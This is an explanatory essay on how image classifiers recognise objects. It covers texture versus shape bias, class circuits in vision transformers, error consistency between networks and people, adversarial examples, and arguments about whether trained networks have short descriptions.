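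Superposition makes circuits much harder to read. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so a high activation may mean any of the three. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations between their meanings.

There is less evidence for these circuits than for curves. *Zoom In* gives an account of the dog circuit but leaves testing it by editing the weights to future work. The account ends with units that detect dog heads in general, so it doesn't explain how the network distinguishes a husky from a malamute. *Zoom In* also reports curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but it offers only what it calls anecdotal evidence that the same features and circuits form across networks.

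### Texture or shape

Curve and dog-head detectors show that InceptionV1 computes shapes, but they don't show how much its labels depend on those shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, investigated this with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A program repainted a photograph of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71% probability and the repainted one "Indian elephant" with 64% probability.

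In one study, people and four convolutional networks classified 1,280 images from 16 everyday categories, each combining the shape of one category with the texture of another. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is known for its curve detectors, but most of these answers from it matched the texture.

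Networks' reliance on texture seems to come more from the training images than from their design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole ImageNet training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images gave answers based on shape 81% of the time.

Later work found several faults in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting carried over colours and pieces of outline as well as texture, and that it covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture around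 the object, without changing the object's outline, consistently raised scores for shape across 86 networks.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel. To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail but kept the strong edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each person or network scored on the unaltered images.

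| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The two ResNets in the table have the same design, which supports the conclusion about training.

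The first is less secure, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 79.5 and 27.6 may therefore be due to this difference. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces, which no training photograph contained, and the researchers acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results.

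The two experiments also measure different things. A network might follow texture when texture and shape disagree, yet manage without it when only shape is left. Part of the dispute is about words, too. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, and Burgert and colleagues might well call the same information local shape. Both sets of results fit the view that an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet depends more on small-scale structure, and less on how the parts are arranged, than people do. (Networks that can use only small patches of an image also do surprisingly well on ImageNet.)

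In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to reporting a network's preference for shape or texture as a ratio, because a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Restricting the permitted labels can also credit a network with a category it didn't choose. If its first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", deleting "rabbit" from the list makes it appear to have recognised a cat. When they allowed all of ImageNet's labels, convolutional networks identified the shape in only 4% of the repainted images and the texture in 21%. The networks identified neither in most cases, so the shape and texture percentages describe a minority of their answers.

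Kim and colleagues' replacement test shows shapes and textures in separate images. The same networks averaged 46% on the shape images and 63% on the texture images. However, they chose classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, for the shape images and classes with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, for the texture images. This is a good way to find out whether a network can use a cue at all, but it is less informative about which cue matters in an ordinary photograph of a dog, which has both.

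Whether networks recognise objects by texture or shape depends on their training and the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on medical and satellite images, and found that the medical networks depended more on colour and the satellite ones more on texture. Even within one test, a single network can answer by shape for some images and by texture for others. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues described as strongly biased towards texture still gave the shape answer in more than a fifth of the cases they counted.

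### Spurious cues

A spurious cue often accompanies a class in the training images but, unlike texture or shape, is not a property of the object. Snow in photographs of wolves is an example. If "wolf" is more likely to be the correct label when snow is present, training can lower the loss by making snow raise the wolf logit. The resulting arithmetic does not distinguish snow from fur. People call snow a spurious cue because they know that the background does not determine whether an animal is a wolf.

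Written words can have a similar effect on CLIP, probably because words in web pictures often name what the pictures show. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) measured this on ImageNet photographs, using words they had selected for their effectiveness. A version of CLIP labelled 57.0% of the unaltered photographs correctly. When a large word was added that left the object visible, its accuracy fell to 34.7%, and it gave the class named by the word in 39.1% of cases.

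They then identified the connections inside the network that carried the word's influence. For each part of the network involved, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without the word, then subtracted activation in that direction when the network classified new pictures. The share of photographs labelled with the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Interfering with random connections did not have the same effect. These results are good evidence that the words affected the label through the connections they had identified.

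A complete category-level explanation has to include spurious cues. If snow raises the wolf logit across many photographs, then snow is part of how that network recognises wolves, even though snow is not a feature of wolves. Researchers can also hold such cues constant and study the rest of the process, as Żukowska and colleagues did for whole classes.

### Class circuits

Żukowska and colleagues started from a class, rather than from units as the InceptionV1 researchers did, and searched for the part of a vision transformer that recognises it. They studied a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and a version of CLIP.

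The method treats the network as parts joined by connections. The parts are the attention heads, which work side by side in an attention step, and the small two-layer networks. Each part adds a vector to the residual stream, and a connection is that vector's contribution to the input of one later part. By a rough count, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 2,000 such connections, far fewer than its millions of weights.

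For each class, the researchers took 128 photographs that the network labelled correctly. They also used a copy of each photograph in which software had replaced the object with plausible background, a technique called inpainting. They ran both versions through the network and recorded what every part of it contributed each time.

The search then tests each connection in turn by replacing what it carries for the original photographs with what it carries for the copies. If this changes the score for the class by less than a set threshold, the search keeps the replacement and leaves the connection out of the circuit. Otherwise, it restores the original contribution. If r(x) is what an earlier part contributes for the original photograph and r(x′) is what it contributes for the copy, then at the end of the search each part receives the sum of r(x) over the connections in the circuit plus the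 sum of r(x′) over all the others.

They define a circuit as faithful if the network still performs nearly as well under this arrangement. On ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept almost all of the accuracy. The best competing method needed roughly ten times as many connections to match this.

Related classes had more similar circuits. The Pembroke corgi circuit shared many more connections with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit, which was most similar to the circuits for rifles. Merging the circuits of two classes also produced a circuit that could tell those classes apart without further training. However, how much categories share may depend heavily on the network and the method. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract on a different search method, reports overlaps between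 categories ranging from under 1% to over 99%.

Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether the circuits carried information about their classes. In one benchmark, researchers insert words for weapons and other dangers into captions, and CLIP ranked such a caption among its best matches for 11.7% of harmless pictures. Suppressing weapon-related activation along the circuits for three kinds of gun reduced this to about 5%. Doing the same to an equal number of random connections reduced it to about 9%, so a good part of the improvement was not specific to the circuits.

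The circuit found for a class also depends on which photographs are used in the search. The search was repeated 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one, was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each would therefore share between 75 and 89. Across ten classes, 34.5% of the connections appeared in at least nine out of ten searches for their class. Connections that start from attention heads were the least stable.

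They interpret this as redundancy: several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job, so a search finds one of many possible circuits. They also note that small differences early in a search can compound, which would make the results vary even if the network had only one circuit. Different photographs of a class may also use partly different connections, so that each sample yields the circuit for its own mix of photographs. This would explain why overlap increased steadily as the samples grew from 8 photographs to 128, but larger samples also reduce ordinary noise. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

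The results support the view that a small, partly stable set of connections carries most of what the network needs from the object to recognise a class. The progression from colours to objects could not show this, because it did not establish which parts of the network affect the label. However, a class circuit explains less than the account of curve detectors does, because it shows where information flows but not what the information represents. Each connection carries 768 numbers for every patch of the image, and the circuit for "Pembroke corgi" doesn't reveal whether they encode ears, short legs or something without a name. The accuracy figures also come from photographs of the class itself, so they show that the circuit still recognises corgis, but not that it rejects everything else.

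For a single photograph, the main difficulty is that the search tests each connection by its overall effect across 128 photographs. Suppose the test averages the effects, as is usual, and one connection raises the logit by 2 in one photograph and does nothing in the other 127. Its average effect is 2 ÷ 128 = 0.0156. The lowest threshold that Żukowska and colleagues used for ViT-B was 0.0164, so the search would discard this connection, even though an effect of 2 logits could easily decide that photograph's label.

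The background is missing from the circuit for a different reason. Inpainting leaves it nearly unchanged, so a connection that carries only background information has almost the same values for both versions of a photograph. Replacing one set of values with the other makes no difference, so the connection is left out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, because they wanted circuits that reflect the object. But the connections outside the circuit stay active when the circuit is tested. They still carry everything the network computes from the background, which can help produce the correct label.

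For a photograph of a wolf in snow, a network might score "wolf" 0.8 higher than "dog". With the wolf painted out, "wolf" might still score 0.6 higher because of the snow. The search would then cover only the connections behind the remaining 0.2. The resulting circuit could correctly describe how the network processes wolves but omit most of the network's reason for this label.

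## How far general knowledge settles single images

A search that averages over 128 photographs can miss whatever decided the label of one of them. Averages over a network's answers have the same weakness. Suppose a network labels 90% of dog photographs correctly and labels most of the others "wolf". Someone who knows this can reasonably predict that the network will label the next dog photograph correctly, but can't tell whether it will be one of the 10% that the network gets wrong. Researchers can measure how much such general knowledge leaves uncertain without looking inside the network.

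### Averages and single cases

Psychologists faced this problem in experiments on hearing. In 1964 David Green used the word "molar" for experiments that average a listener's answers over many different sounds, and argued for a "molecular" approach that would predict the answer to each sound. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They note that Green also expected accuracy to become a poor way of comparing models once they improved.

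An average over many trials can hide how a listener chooses between sounds. Wright and Saberi (1999), in *Strategies used to detect auditory signals in small sets of random maskers*, asked four people which of two bursts of sound contained a 1,000-hertz tone. Each burst also contained ten other tones, in one of ten fixed combinations. When the target tone was quiet and the two bursts had different combinations, most listeners chose more by the combinations than by the target, favouring certain combinations whether or not the tone was there. An average over all the trials would have shown only that the tone was hard to hear.

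Wright and Saberi found this bias by grouping the answers to repeated presentations of the same combination, a method Green called "quasimolecular". Studies of how people see images often do the same, because one person may give different answers to the same picture on different days. A trained network gives the same image the same logits every time, so one run is enough.

### Twenty-four objects, image by image

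Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) made the best-known comparison of the two levels for object recognition, in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*. They built three-dimensional computer models of 24 objects, including a camel, a dog and an elephant. A program drew each object 100 times in random positions, sizes and orientations, each time on an unrelated background, which gave 2,400 images.

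On each trial, a participant saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects had been in it. The 24 objects made 276 possible pairs. The researchers collected 927,296 trials from 1,472 people online and 836,117 from five macaque monkeys, which touched a screen for drops of juice. They also took leading convolutional networks of the time, retrained each network's last layer to choose among the 24 objects, and gave them the same tasks.

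For each pair of objects, the researchers calculated how well people, monkeys and networks could tell the two apart, then correlated each system's scores with the human scores. People's answers vary from trial to trial, so even a perfect copy of the average person would not correlate perfectly with the data. To correct for this, the researchers split each system's trials in half and measured how well the halves agreed. They then divided the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two systems' agreement figures, so that a perfect copy would score 1.0. For example, if the raw correlation is 0.54, and the agreement figures are 0.81 for people and 1.0 for the network, the corrected value is 0.54 ÷ √(0.81 × 1.0) = 0.60.

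They then repeated the comparison for single images, using 240 of the pictures, ten per object, each with about 1,400 human trials. Pictures of a difficult object tend to be difficult, so they subtracted the object's average score from each picture's score. If people's average score for dogs is 2.0 and one dog picture scores 1.4, that picture counts as −0.6. The most detailed measure also scores each picture separately against each alternative object, since a picture of a dog may be easy to tell from an elephant and hard to tell from a camel. The table gives the corrected correlations with the human scores. Of the networks, Inception-v3 matched people best. The last column is for a separate group of five people.

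| What the scores describe | Inception-v3 | Monkeys | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objects | above 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Single images | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Single images against each alternative | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

For pairs of objects, all of these networks scored above 0.8, higher than the monkeys. People, monkeys and networks all tended to confuse camels with dogs, for instance. For single images, the monkeys scored higher than the networks. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the explainable variation that one system's scores account for. Inception-v3 accounted for about 38% of the variation in how hard people found the images (0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38), compared with 59% for the monkeys and 92% for the other people. When the alternatives were scored separately, the network's share fell to 28% and the other people's share fell to 59%, so people also differ a good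 deal from one another at that level of detail.

Even for people, the object in a picture explained less than half of the variation in difficulty. After the researchers subtracted each object's average score, 52% of the variation in the human scores remained.

People, monkeys and Inception-v3 all did better on average when the object was large, central and in a familiar pose. But size, position, pose and contrast together explained only about 10% of the variation in how the networks' scores differed from people's. Rajalingham and colleagues also tried giving Inception-v3 an input that was sharp in the centre and coarse at the edges, like the eye's, and training it on images like those in the test. Neither change brought its results on single images significantly closer to people's.

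The networks' departures from people were far from random. Copies of Inception-v3 trained from different random starting weights shared 79% of the variation in their departures, and Inception-v3 shared 70% with networks of other designs. Extra training on computer-drawn objects lowered the shared variation to 57%, a bigger change than a new design made. The monkeys' departures shared only 39% of their variation with the network's, and 17% on the images that people found hardest. Something about these networks, or the photographs they were trained on, made the same pictures unexpectedly hard or easy for all of them.

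Rajalingham and colleagues compared networks with primates, and their results do not explain why any network gave any label. The correlation of 0.62 measures how well human difficulty predicts the network's difficulty, not how well someone could predict the network's answers from a good account of the network itself. Still, the study shows that two systems can behave almost alike on classes of object and quite differently on individual pictures. Knowing how often a network confuses camels with dogs is therefore not enough to determine its answers to particular pictures of camels.

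### Agreement beyond chance

Few studies can collect 1,400 trials per image. Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure called error consistency, which needs only one answer per image from each of two classifiers, either of which may be a person. It shows how much their errors fall on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone predict.

Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate will agree on many images even if their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Suppose that they actually agree on 76% of images. Out of 100 images, the results might be:

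| | Unrelated errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 |
| Only the first right | 16 | 12 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 12 |

Error consistency is the agreement above chance divided by the most that it could have been:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

An error consistency of 1 means that the two classifiers err on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance predicts. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret the values in between as the proportion of results that one classifier copies from the other. If two classifiers are equally accurate, a value of 0.25 is what one would see if the second copied a quarter of its results from the first and was right or wrong independently on the rest. With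 chance agreement of 68%, the two would agree on 76 out of 100 images: the 25 copied results and 51 of the other 75.

Geirhos and colleagues calculated error consistency for sixteen convolutional networks, using human answers from the earlier experiments on texture and shape. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people had an average error consistency of 0.331 with one another, but only 0.068 with ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Low agreement between people and networks is unsurprising on these pictures, because the two often follow different cues. But agreement was also close to zero on line drawings, which have hardly any texture.

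More accurate networks err more like people on some kinds of pictures but not on others. In the experiment by Rajalingham and colleagues, the more accurate designs also matched people more closely on single images. Geirhos and colleagues found the same trend for silhouettes, no trend for line drawings or for pictures with conflicting cues, and the opposite trend for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

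Error consistency is limited evidence about how a classifier works. A high value would not prove that two classifiers use the same procedure, just as two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same sorted list. The measure also doesn't depend on which wrong label a classifier gives, so two networks count as agreeing if one calls a husky "wolf" and the other calls it "fire engine".

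The highest possible error consistency also depends on the two classifiers' accuracies. If one is right on 95% of images and the other on 60%, they can agree on at most 65%, when the weaker one misses every image the stronger one misses. Chance agreement is 59%, so error consistency cannot exceed 0.06 ÷ 0.41 = 0.15. A low value may therefore reflect a difference in accuracy. So Klein and colleagues advise researchers to choose images on which people are right about half the time.

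They also found that the measure is noisy. In their simulations with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in earlier work. When they reanalysed a comparison of 52 networks with people on distorted photographs, people were still more consistent with one another than networks were with people. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

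### More accurate networks, different errors

The networks in these early comparisons were usually worse than people at recognising distorted images, but that had changed by 2025. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 networks on distortions unlikely to appear even in training sets gathered from the whole web. One distortion rebuilt the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covered it with small patches from other pictures. Nineteen people sorted the distorted images into 16 categories in a laboratory. They averaged 47.0% correct, and the best of them scored 55.2%. The best network, a large vision transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%, and GPT-4o scored 54.1%.

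The error consistency between these networks and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, though the paper's main text gives the range as 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks have become better than people without becoming more like people. The test with pasted patches is a likely example. At full strength, the patches hid about 92% of the object, but some networks still gave the right answer, probably because they could use bits of the background.

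The conclusion is plausible, but these values are hard to interpret on their own. Only one person saw each distorted image, so the data can't show how much people agreed with one another about the same image. Li and colleagues also appear to have pooled all strengths of distortion when calculating each value. Strong distortions make images harder for people and networks alike, which would produce some agreement even between classifiers that had nothing else in common.

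Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, addressed the second problem by grouping distortions according to how much they lowered human accuracy. They used the distorted photographs that Klein and colleagues had reanalysed, but excluded those on which people did no better than guessing. Convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did on moderately hard images, while the reverse was true on very hard images. CLIP and similar models were the most consistently similar to people at both levels, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another. Comparing types of network is more reliable than ranking single networks because each type includes several, although only four people saw each kind of distortion.

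Xu and colleagues also counted how often two observers who both got an image wrong gave it the same wrong label. For very hard images with reduced contrast, people agreed closely on which pictures they could not recognise but hardly at all on the wrong labels they gave them. Someone who could predict exactly which pictures a classifier would get wrong might therefore still be unable to predict its labels for them. Explaining why a husky was labelled "wolf" requires explaining the choice of label as well as the error.

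### Images that every network misses

Some pictures seem to be hard for any classifier. If so, general knowledge about images might explain some single errors, since the cause would lie in the photograph rather than in the details of one network. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks of five designs to sort close-up photographs of skin into eight diagnoses. All five designs misclassified the same 823 images.

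Shuffling each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, without changing the number of errors, showed how many shared errors chance would produce. In 95% of the shuffles, all five networks had between 0 and 3 errors in common. This rules out every image being equally hard, but it doesn't show why the 823 were harder. The networks had all learned from the same photographs, so they might have acquired the same faults.

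Cino and colleagues therefore showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 of the difficult images and 80 images that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the recorded ones for 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images. Wrong labels probably don't explain much of this, because 245 of the 254 difficult images whose labels the researchers could trace had a diagnosis confirmed by examining tissue under a microscope.

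The comparison exaggerates how closely dermatologists and networks agree because it includes only images that every network got wrong and images that every network got right. Even so, the dermatologists had not learned from the networks' training set, so their difficulties suggest that the images themselves were part of the problem. Poor quality was one reason, as the dermatologists marked 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise inadequate, and such images were more common in the difficult group. Cino and colleagues do not determine what else made the images difficult.

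However, the images alone can't explain why different observers find the same ones hard. Kell, Bokor and colleagues (2022), in *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques*, tested this with 400 images of four objects and the single-image measure that Rajalingham and colleagues had used. The results of marmosets, monkeys that weigh about 350 grams, correlated with people's at 0.73, compared with 0.77 for macaques. AlexNet was about as accurate as the marmosets, but its correlation with people was only 0.52. If some images were harder than others for any competent observer, the network should have matched people as closely as the marmosets did. A correlation of 0.52 is still well above zero, so some images are probably hard for almost everyone, and each kind of observer probably also has difficulties of its own.

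Blur in a photograph can therefore be a good explanation of why a network failed to recognise a melanoma, but it doesn't explain why the network diagnosed a harmless mole rather than any of six other wrong conditions. The blurred image still contains whatever led the network to that diagnosis.

### Two pictures that look the same

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make a particular network give it a different label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such pictures in 2013. They are counterfactual images in the broad sense, but the changes to the pixels are usually too slight for people to see.

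Tiny changes to a very large number of pixel values can add up to change the label a network gives an image. Suppose a network receives a photograph as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1 and labels it "dog", with a margin of 0.8 over "wolf". Each number has a slope, which is how fast the margin rises or falls as that number increases. The backward calculation used in training can find all the slopes at once. Assume that they average 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. The smallest brightness change an ordinary image file can store is 1/255, or about 0.004. Changing one number by that amount, in whichever direction favours "wolf", lowers the margin by about 0.01 ÷ 255 = 0.00004. Changing all of them this way lowers it by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255 = 5.9, more than seven times the margin.

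Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, because their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388, so random changes would shift the margin by around 388 × 0.01 ÷ 255 = 0.015. This is why ordinary camera noise rarely changes a label that has a large margin, even though a calculated change of the same size can.

The slope of 0.01 is invented. In a real network, the slopes also change with the picture, because ReLU units switch on and off, but over such small changes they often stay steady enough for the sum to work. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in 2014. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% probability, then "gibbon" with 99.3% after an invisible change to the pixels. Other researchers later traced the curve and dog-head detectors in GoogLeNet.

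A category-level explanation that refers to ears, fur, outlines or backgrounds describes both versions of the panda image in the same way, so it predicts the same label for both and must be wrong about one. One could reply that the explanation is incomplete, because if the network responds to invisible patterns, those patterns belong in an account of how it recognises pandas.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues supported this reply with an experiment in 2019. They took small photographs from ten classes and altered each one slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another class, chosen at random. They then changed the photograph's label to match. To a person, most of the resulting images looked mislabelled, with dogs called "ship" and horses called "frog". A new network trained only on these images still classified about 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.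 Since the visible objects had no useful connection with the new labels, the network must have learned from patterns in the slight alterations, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of each class. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples often exploit real features that help to predict the label but that people cannot see.

Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year by constructing adversarial changes from which a new network learned almost nothing about ordinary photographs. Some adversarial patterns therefore seem to be quirks of one network. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner questioned whether even the useful patterns are features of the objects. A pattern can predict a class well and still be an artefact, a by-product of how networks process images, much as lens flare is a by-product of how a camera handles light. An artefact may be informative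 to someone who understands where it comes from, so Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of these artefacts before deciding which patterns to trust.

Whether the patterns belong to pandas or to the processing matters less for explaining the network's label. They changed the margin either way, so a faithful explanation has to include them. But no one could follow an explanation that listed a slope for each of 150,528 numbers, and the slopes for one photograph would be wrong for the next.

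## Whether a trained network has a short description

A list of 150,528 slopes is too long for anyone to follow. Some researchers think a different format would not solve the problem, because no short description of a trained network exists. If they are right, and if single classifications have no short description either, every explanation that people can follow will leave out something important about how the network chose a label.

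### Lillicrap and Kording's argument

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made this case partly to persuade neuroscientists to study how brains learn. The argument has five steps:

1. A program that defines an object recogniser and trains it takes fewer than 100 lines of code, and students can learn to understand those lines in a course.
2. Training sets millions of weights, and most of the information in them comes from the world.
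3. Much of the world consists of arbitrary facts, which nobody can compress into a few rules.
4. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
5. So people understand how a network learns, but not how the trained network classifies.

The third step rests on examples such as balloons. Adults know that balloons are usually made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. No general rule would let anyone work out these facts. Lillicrap and Kording base the fourth step on the experience that a compact description of a training method lets researchers vary it and apply it to new problems. They accept that people may one day learn to understand systems that have no compact description.

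Their conclusion covers categories as well as single images. They write that, apart from pointing to the weights and the arithmetic, "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". They knew that researchers had visualised units, removed units and found images that fool networks, but they thought none of this amounted to a good understanding of a network such as AlexNet. So, in their view, the only category-level explanation yet available is an account of how the network learned.

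They wrote this in July 2019, before the detailed work on curve detectors in InceptionV1. They said they would change their minds if there were a language in which people could write a powerful recogniser directly, without training it. Researchers later built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand. This meets the standard for one family of units in an early layer, but it is still far from writing a whole classifier.

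The training code is short because it leaves out the images, but the code, the random starting weights and the training images together determine what a network will do. Lillicrap and Kording accept this, and propose dividing any account of a network into compact principles and incompressible data. But then "understanding how a network learns" means understanding the training procedure. Nobody could have predicted from CLIP's training code that a written word in an image would change the label CLIP gives it.

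### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compression with two games. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, will never lose. Nobody knows such a list for Go. They estimate that there are about 10 to the power of 1,600 reasonably likely Go games, and they think that useful rules for Go have a "heavy tail", meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones would still improve a player's results a great deal. People have long tried to reduce the game to instructions in books, largely without success.

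In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and one short rule about the sizes of the heaps gives perfect play however many counters there are. So the number of possible games can't be what makes Go hard to compress. The comparison works better for Go's heavy tail of rare cases, which object recognition plausibly has too. A few rules about muzzles, ears and fur might cover most photographs of dogs, but the rest would include many unusual cases, such as dogs in jumpers, seen from behind or behind fences, each too rare to matter much alone.

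### How far ImageNet networks compress

Lillicrap and Kording also give a figure. Networks trained on ImageNet, they report, cannot readily be compressed to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. One of the works they cite for this gives a much higher figure. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, kept a network's random starting weights and let training move them only along a limited number of random directions:

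weights = starting weights + P × w

Here P is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of d numbers. Training changes only w, and a computer can regenerate everything else from a random seed. The researchers raised d until the network reached 90% of its usual accuracy. A network with 199,210 weights that recognised handwritten digits needed only about 750 numbers. On ImageNet, a network with 1.25 million weights needed more than 500,000, and limits on time and memory prevented a better estimate.

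Later work went well below 100,000 numbers. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) improved on the random directions and rounded the numbers in w to a few permitted values. They compressed an ImageNet network to 46.3 kilobytes, compared with 358 in earlier work that Lillicrap and Kording had mentioned as a possible exception. At the usual 32 bits per number, 46.3 kilobytes has room for about 12,000 numbers. However, they could guarantee mathematically only that the network's error rate on new images was below about 94%, while random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 99.9%. The true error rate may be far lower, but the result doesn't establish that 46 kilobytes is enough for a good classifier. Small networks that engineers would use in practice are much larger. The smallest in *Comparative Analysis of Lightweight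 CNNs for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) had 825,000 weights, for an easier version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

So 100,000 is not a firm lower limit, and the number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much it has stored. When Li and colleagues compared 20 networks that recognise digits, the largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest but needed only 1.33 times as many adjustable numbers.

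The same methods can test the claim that arbitrary facts do not compress. Li and colleagues assigned random labels to the 50,000 digit images, so that a network could only memorise them. The count of numbers the network needed rose from about 750 to 190,000, or 3.8 per label. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the first is based on accuracy on new images and the second on accuracy on the training images, but the difference is very large.

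Lotfi and colleagues prove that random labels almost never compress. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁺¹ programs that are at least c bits shorter. Each program produces only one string, so at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ⁺¹ of the strings can have such a program. For c = 10, that is one string in 512. A network that reproduced random labels perfectly would be a description of those labels, so it could hardly ever be shorter than they are.

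Real labels, unlike arbitrary ones, group images that have something in common. All sevens do, which is why the digit recogniser compressed so well, and so do dogs, to a lesser degree. Lillicrap and Kording are right about arbitrary facts, but object categories are only partly arbitrary.

A network stored in a small file can still be unintelligible. The 46.3 kilobytes would hold about 8,000 words of English, which anyone could read in an hour, but nobody could understand the compressed network by reading it, because each of its numbers slightly shifts a huge number of weights in random directions. To classify a picture, the computer must first expand the file into the full set of weights, and a printout of its arithmetic would be as long as it was before compression. *PRANC* (2022) describes a similar method, which stores a network as a random seed and the coefficients for mixing random networks.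 Lillicrap and Kording stress that people cannot understand compressed networks. They argue that understanding requires compactness, so a smaller file would remove only one of the obstacles to understanding.

### Wolfram's stronger claim

Lillicrap and Kording think that someone may yet find a meaningful description of an ImageNet network. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram is more pessimistic. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he argues that training usually picks out a complicated computation that happens to give the right results, rather than building something with a mechanism that people could describe. He compares a trained network to a wall made from stones that were lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those were the stones available.

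Wolfram bases this on his idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if there is no way to work out its result with much less effort than running every step. He thinks that even very simple programs are often irreducible, and that training draws on such programs because they are varied.

His evidence comes mostly from toy systems called rule arrays. A rule array is a grid of black and white cells in which a program computes each row from the row above. Each position uses one of two simple rules, and these choices correspond to a network's weights. To train an array, the program changes the rule at one random position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. One goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Different runs found different arrays that achieved this, and most showed no recognisable procedure. Arrays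 trained to compute a simple numerical function looked equally disorderly.

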